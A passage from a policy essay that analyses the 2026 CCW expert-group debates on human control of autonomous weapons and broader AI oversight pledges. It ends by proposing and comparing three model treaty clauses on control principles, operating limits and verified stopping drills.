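Under measure C, a weapon must not significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention. Testers could try to provoke such a change in a simulation, but it is harder to settle which human must intervene. Belgium worried that a weapon might send its proposed changes to someone at the manufacturer for approval, so it wanted the text to specify a human operating the system. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that violate humanitarian law, arguing that lawful updates may happen within limits people have already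 set. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair later replaced "substantially" with "material" for clarity, but an inspector could not measure either standard.

Measure D requires that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself, or both. The United States objected to the first part, saying that humanitarian law "does not abstractly impose time limits" on weapons. It preferred a duty to neutralise a weapon "to the extent feasible" once it no longer serves its military purpose, and cited the CCW's protocol on mines. The protocol does contain such a rule, but for mines other than anti-personnel ones. For scattered anti-personnel mines, it sets limits of 30 and 120 days. So governments have already accepted time limits on some weapons that kill people without an operator, though a fixed number of days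 suits a mine better than a drone.

Measure E would have confined the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. The draft of July 2026 left out the restriction on targets, and ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a stricter version, limited to objects that are military by nature. A tank will still be a military object when the weapon reaches it, but a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters by the afternoon. An inspector could check a weapon's list of targets against this rule more easily than against almost any rule in the draft. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the draft did not contain.

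Governments also disagreed about whether a state had to apply all the measures. Israel, Canada and Australia regarded them as tools to use when circumstances required. The ICRC said all of them were necessary, although the details would vary. Norway thought the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording may have been good diplomacy, but no state could fail an inspection under such a rule.

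### Care, control and word order

The United States objected to the term "human control". In March 2026 it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations considered too weak to protect civilians, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* (Varella, 2026). Varella works for a group that campaigns for a ban. The American phrase has some merit because military lawyers already know how to judge whether a commander acted carefully and in good faith on the information available, whereas humanitarian law contains no general rule on human control of weapons.

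Pakistan explained in September that such wording would leave out capacity. It called capacity "an ability to act" and care "a standard of conduct". If the rule required only care, a diligent commander would satisfy it whatever the weapon could do, just as a driver can be very careful in a car with no brakes.

By then the argument had moved to word order. The chair had proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because some people might infer from the original phrase that humans must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan, which preferred the original, said the new version suggested that "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both nouns.

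The position of the adjective, on which diplomats spent their last week, affects the meaning. The United Kingdom argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military may need, and a fuel limit or an automatic cut-off can control a weapon. In the new order, "control" can cover such devices even when no person operates them. The ISO/IEC specification has the same weakness, since it allows one program to be the controller of another. A treaty could avoid the problem by stating which tasks a person must perform and which a machine may perform, instead of relying on word order.

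Belgium recalled that "human judgement and control" was already a compromise for states that had wanted "meaningful human control". The group had thus retreated twice from the phrase that began the debate, without defining "control" either time.

### Whether someone must be able to intervene

The chair's version allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from an attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with humanitarian law. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a critical loophole, because it would let machines attack without supervision during operation. Pakistan found another loophole in the proviso, because a state could meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not constrain what the weapon did next.

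Ireland proposed closing the gap by requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. This capacity resembles the power that constructive possession requires. Ireland also stated that the requirement did not imply constant direct control.

Singapore replied that in air defence, when missiles arrive within seconds, a human is unlikely to have time to intervene meaningfully, so a duty to retain that capacity throughout would be impossible to fulfil. Finland added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. It also suggested that an autonomous weapon might do better than a person, because its software can call off an attack at any point. That would benefit civilians, but it is an odd example of human control because the software would make the decision.

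Israel had "serious concerns" about Ireland's wording. It also objected to the chair's proviso, which might require a human determination for each specific use, and wanted the rule to focus on whether the result was lawful. On that view, designers and planners could exercise control entirely in advance. But nobody can observe a lawful result until after the attack, so the rule would give a commander very little guidance beforehand.

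The ICRC took a position between these. In its view, users must control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. It agreed with several governments that humanitarian law does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon itself. The ICRC's standard would permit Singapore's air defences if their operators had set suitable limits, but not a drone whose users cannot predict whom it will attack, even if they have a button to recall it.

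Controlling effects seems to me the right aim, but circumstances can change after a weapon is launched. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol an empty valley for two days and attack any tank it finds. Thirty hours later, refugees start to walk through the valley. The officer's judgement was sound when she made it, and the drone is still within its limits, but she still controls the effects only if she can call it back. With an interceptor that flies for eight seconds, circumstances have almost no time to change.

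Norway came close to recognising this in its amendment, under which people would have to retain the capacity to act on their judgement "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". Norway told Singapore that this did not mean constant control, only that someone with a legal duty to make a judgement at a certain moment must be able to apply it to the weapon at that moment. Ireland was concerned that a long time could pass between a human judgement and its effects. In response, the United States offered a measure on redirecting, suspending or cancelling an attack "to the extent feasible".

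The two sides were therefore closer than their slogans suggested, as Pakistan also noticed. They still disagreed mainly about what should happen when intervention is not feasible. The American wording lets the user carry on. A stricter rule would require the user to choose a weapon or a mission for which intervention is feasible, at least if the mission lasts long enough for the facts to change.

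### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3; UNODA, 2026) by consensus on 4 September. Paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can find, choose and attack a target, with deadly results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The international lawyer Aurel Sari, who quotes this characterisation in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the characterisation only a mixed success.

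Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The adopted version requires only that they operate together. The chair thought this meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may find a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next, so it may be impossible to list the weapon's parts in advance. An inspector has to know what a weapon includes before testing whether people control it.

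Before the adoption, the chair recorded how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, he said that a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose. A weapon also counts as autonomous if people give it a category of targets and it selects which members of the category to attack. This does not apply if people have picked out a particular formation themselves. The distinction is useful because an inspector could tell from the mission orders whether a person chose a specific column of tanks or only the category "tank".

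Paragraph 25 determines which weapons the rules cover. A capability test makes sense for that purpose, much as a broad test of possession makes sense for deciding who needs a firearms licence. But the test does not establish whether anyone controls a particular weapon.

The states kept their different interpretations of control, as Sari's subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?", suggests. Türkiye put its own on record that afternoon, when the report was nearly complete. It said that references "throughout the text" to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that the word "must" only reflected obligations each state already had. Türkiye was within its rights, and its candour may have helped to produce consensus. But another government could vote for the same paragraphs believing that they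 required far more.

Campaigners were disappointed but wanted to build on the result. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) described the adopted text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty, although the text did not fully reflect the group's progress.

The CCW's Review Conference ended on 21 November with a pledge of further talks to develop new rules within two years, according to *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia, Israel and others opposed this. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse". Two years is long enough to agree on definitions and tests, if governments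 choose to spend the time on them.

### Proposals for AI in general

Outside the weapons talks, leaders have endorsed human control in broader terms. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an appeal his office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

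The parts on disclosure and independent checks are more promising than the general commitment to keeping control, which a government can sign without changing anything. Whether a government has reported an incident to the others is a yes-or-no question. The compact would be most useful if it specified what a report must contain, such as how long a system kept running after somebody tried to stop it. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That could help Britain avoid a law that its partners ignore, but it also means Britain will ask other governments to accept principles without a domestic law to offer as an example.

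The United States and China have come close to shared wording but have not produced any. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

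These are three different commitments. "Guardrails" need not involve humans. The Chinese phrase covers every kind of AI and has no exceptions. Bessent's version covers only military decisions, and being involved in a decision is much weaker than controlling it, since an officer who presses "approve" every nine seconds is involved without being in control. If a Chinese system and an American system both acted before anyone could intervene, each government could accuse the other of a breach and deny having committed one itself.

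A state's support for the principle of human control is a poor guide to whether it will accept a test, which also suggests caution about the broad phrase. In Geneva, China wanted human control to be a core element of the text on weapons but opposed listing limits on scale, duration and area. The United States refused the phrase "human control" in March but was willing to discuss particular measures, including some that were clearer than the chair's.

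A narrower subject may make agreement easier. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of verification, but because it covers a single decision, each government can at least work out which of its own officers and machines it applies to.

### Three model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations for comparison, and no government has proposed them. "Listed" systems are those that an annex to the treaty would name or describe.

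- **Principle:** "Each Party shall keep its AI systems under human control at all times."
- **Limits:** "A Party may use a listed system only within limits on its targets or tasks, area, duration and number of actions. A named person shall set the limits, and the system shall not be able to change them."
- **Stopping:** "A Party shall be able to stop each listed system before it takes more harmful actions than the Annex allows, and shall demonstrate this every year in a drill before inspectors."

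| Clause | Clarity | Verifiability | Acceptability to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Poor, since "control" could mean direct, indirect, effective or overall control | Very poor | High as a political statement, though the United States has resisted "human control" for weapons |
| Limits | Good, if the annex sets maximum limits | Fair for physical limits and logs, poor for software | Moderate, since it develops measures already under discussion, but China and others resist fixed limits |
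| Stopping | Very good once the annex has numbers | Good during a drill, weaker afterwards | Low for weapons, perhaps moderate for civilian systems |

The principle clause's one advantage is that governments might sign it next year. They could then set up a secretariat and a schedule of meetings, and add detail later. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that a term left undefined can stay undefined for a long time. The clause is also too strict if read literally, because it would prohibit air-defence systems that many likely signatories already use.

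Singapore's air defences could pass under the limits clause. Someone would decide beforehand that the system may attack only incoming missiles, within a set distance of the base, during one alert. Inspectors could verify physical limits fairly well, because a drone whose battery lasts forty minutes cannot patrol for two days, whatever its software. Software limits are harder to verify, because an army could show inspectors one version and install another when they leave. Logs would help after a suspicious attack if the state handed them over unaltered.

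The two-day drone in the valley would also pass, which is the clause's main weakness. A further sentence could require that a person be able to suspend any system that can act more than 30 minutes after the last human decision. The figure is only an example, but such a rule would answer Singapore's objection without giving up Ireland's aim. The strongest military objection is that enemies jam radio signals, and armies want autonomous drones partly because they keep working without a link. If a drone had to stop whenever it lost contact, jamming it would be as effective as shooting it down. An army could accept that vulnerability, or it could limit drones without a reliable link to missions shorter than 30 minutes. China told the expert group that some small autonomous weapons already deactivate when they lose their connection, so making drones stop when they lose contact is at least technically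 possible.

The stopping clause comes closest to meeting the criteria for an oversight standard, but it is also the one states are least likely to accept for weapons, because no army wants rivals to learn how quickly its crews react. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by letting a state cover sensitive equipment during an inspection, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. Inspectors of an AI system could likewise report only whether it stopped within the permitted number of actions, and keep the exact time secret. Even so, states' willingness to inspect each other has limits. In the convention's first 25 years, no member used its right to demand an inspection of another at short notice.

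For civilian AI the same clause looks more realistic. Governments already inspect power stations and aircraft for safety, and a company's stopping time is rarely a state secret. A treaty could have national inspectors run the drills and exchange results, with occasional visits from abroad. It would have to state which systems each government answers for, and "its AI systems" is too vague. The treaty could instead adapt the chemical weapons formula and make each state responsible for listed systems that it owns or possesses and for those running in any place under its jurisdiction or control. For a copy held by somebody else, the treaty could use the test from *Henderson*, which is whether the state can still use the copy or direct its use.

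Since no government can halt every copy of a published model, a treaty would also need a separate rule on publishing weights. States that see open models as their best chance of competing with American companies would probably resist such a rule.

Any numbers will also go out of date as systems get faster, and amending a treaty can take decades. Putting the numbers in an annex with an easier amendment procedure would help. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used such a procedure in 2019 to add Novichok nerve agents to its lists of controlled chemicals, the year after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England. That was the first change to the lists in the 22 years since the convention took effect, and an annex on AI would need updating far more often.

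For weapons, I would choose the limits clause with the added sentence on suspension, because it draws mostly on measures that governments have already debated line by line. The stopping clause is a better starting point for the Manchester Compact. If that proves too ambitious for 2027, the Compact's members could each start by running one drill on a civilian system and publishing how many harmful actions the system would have taken before it stopped.
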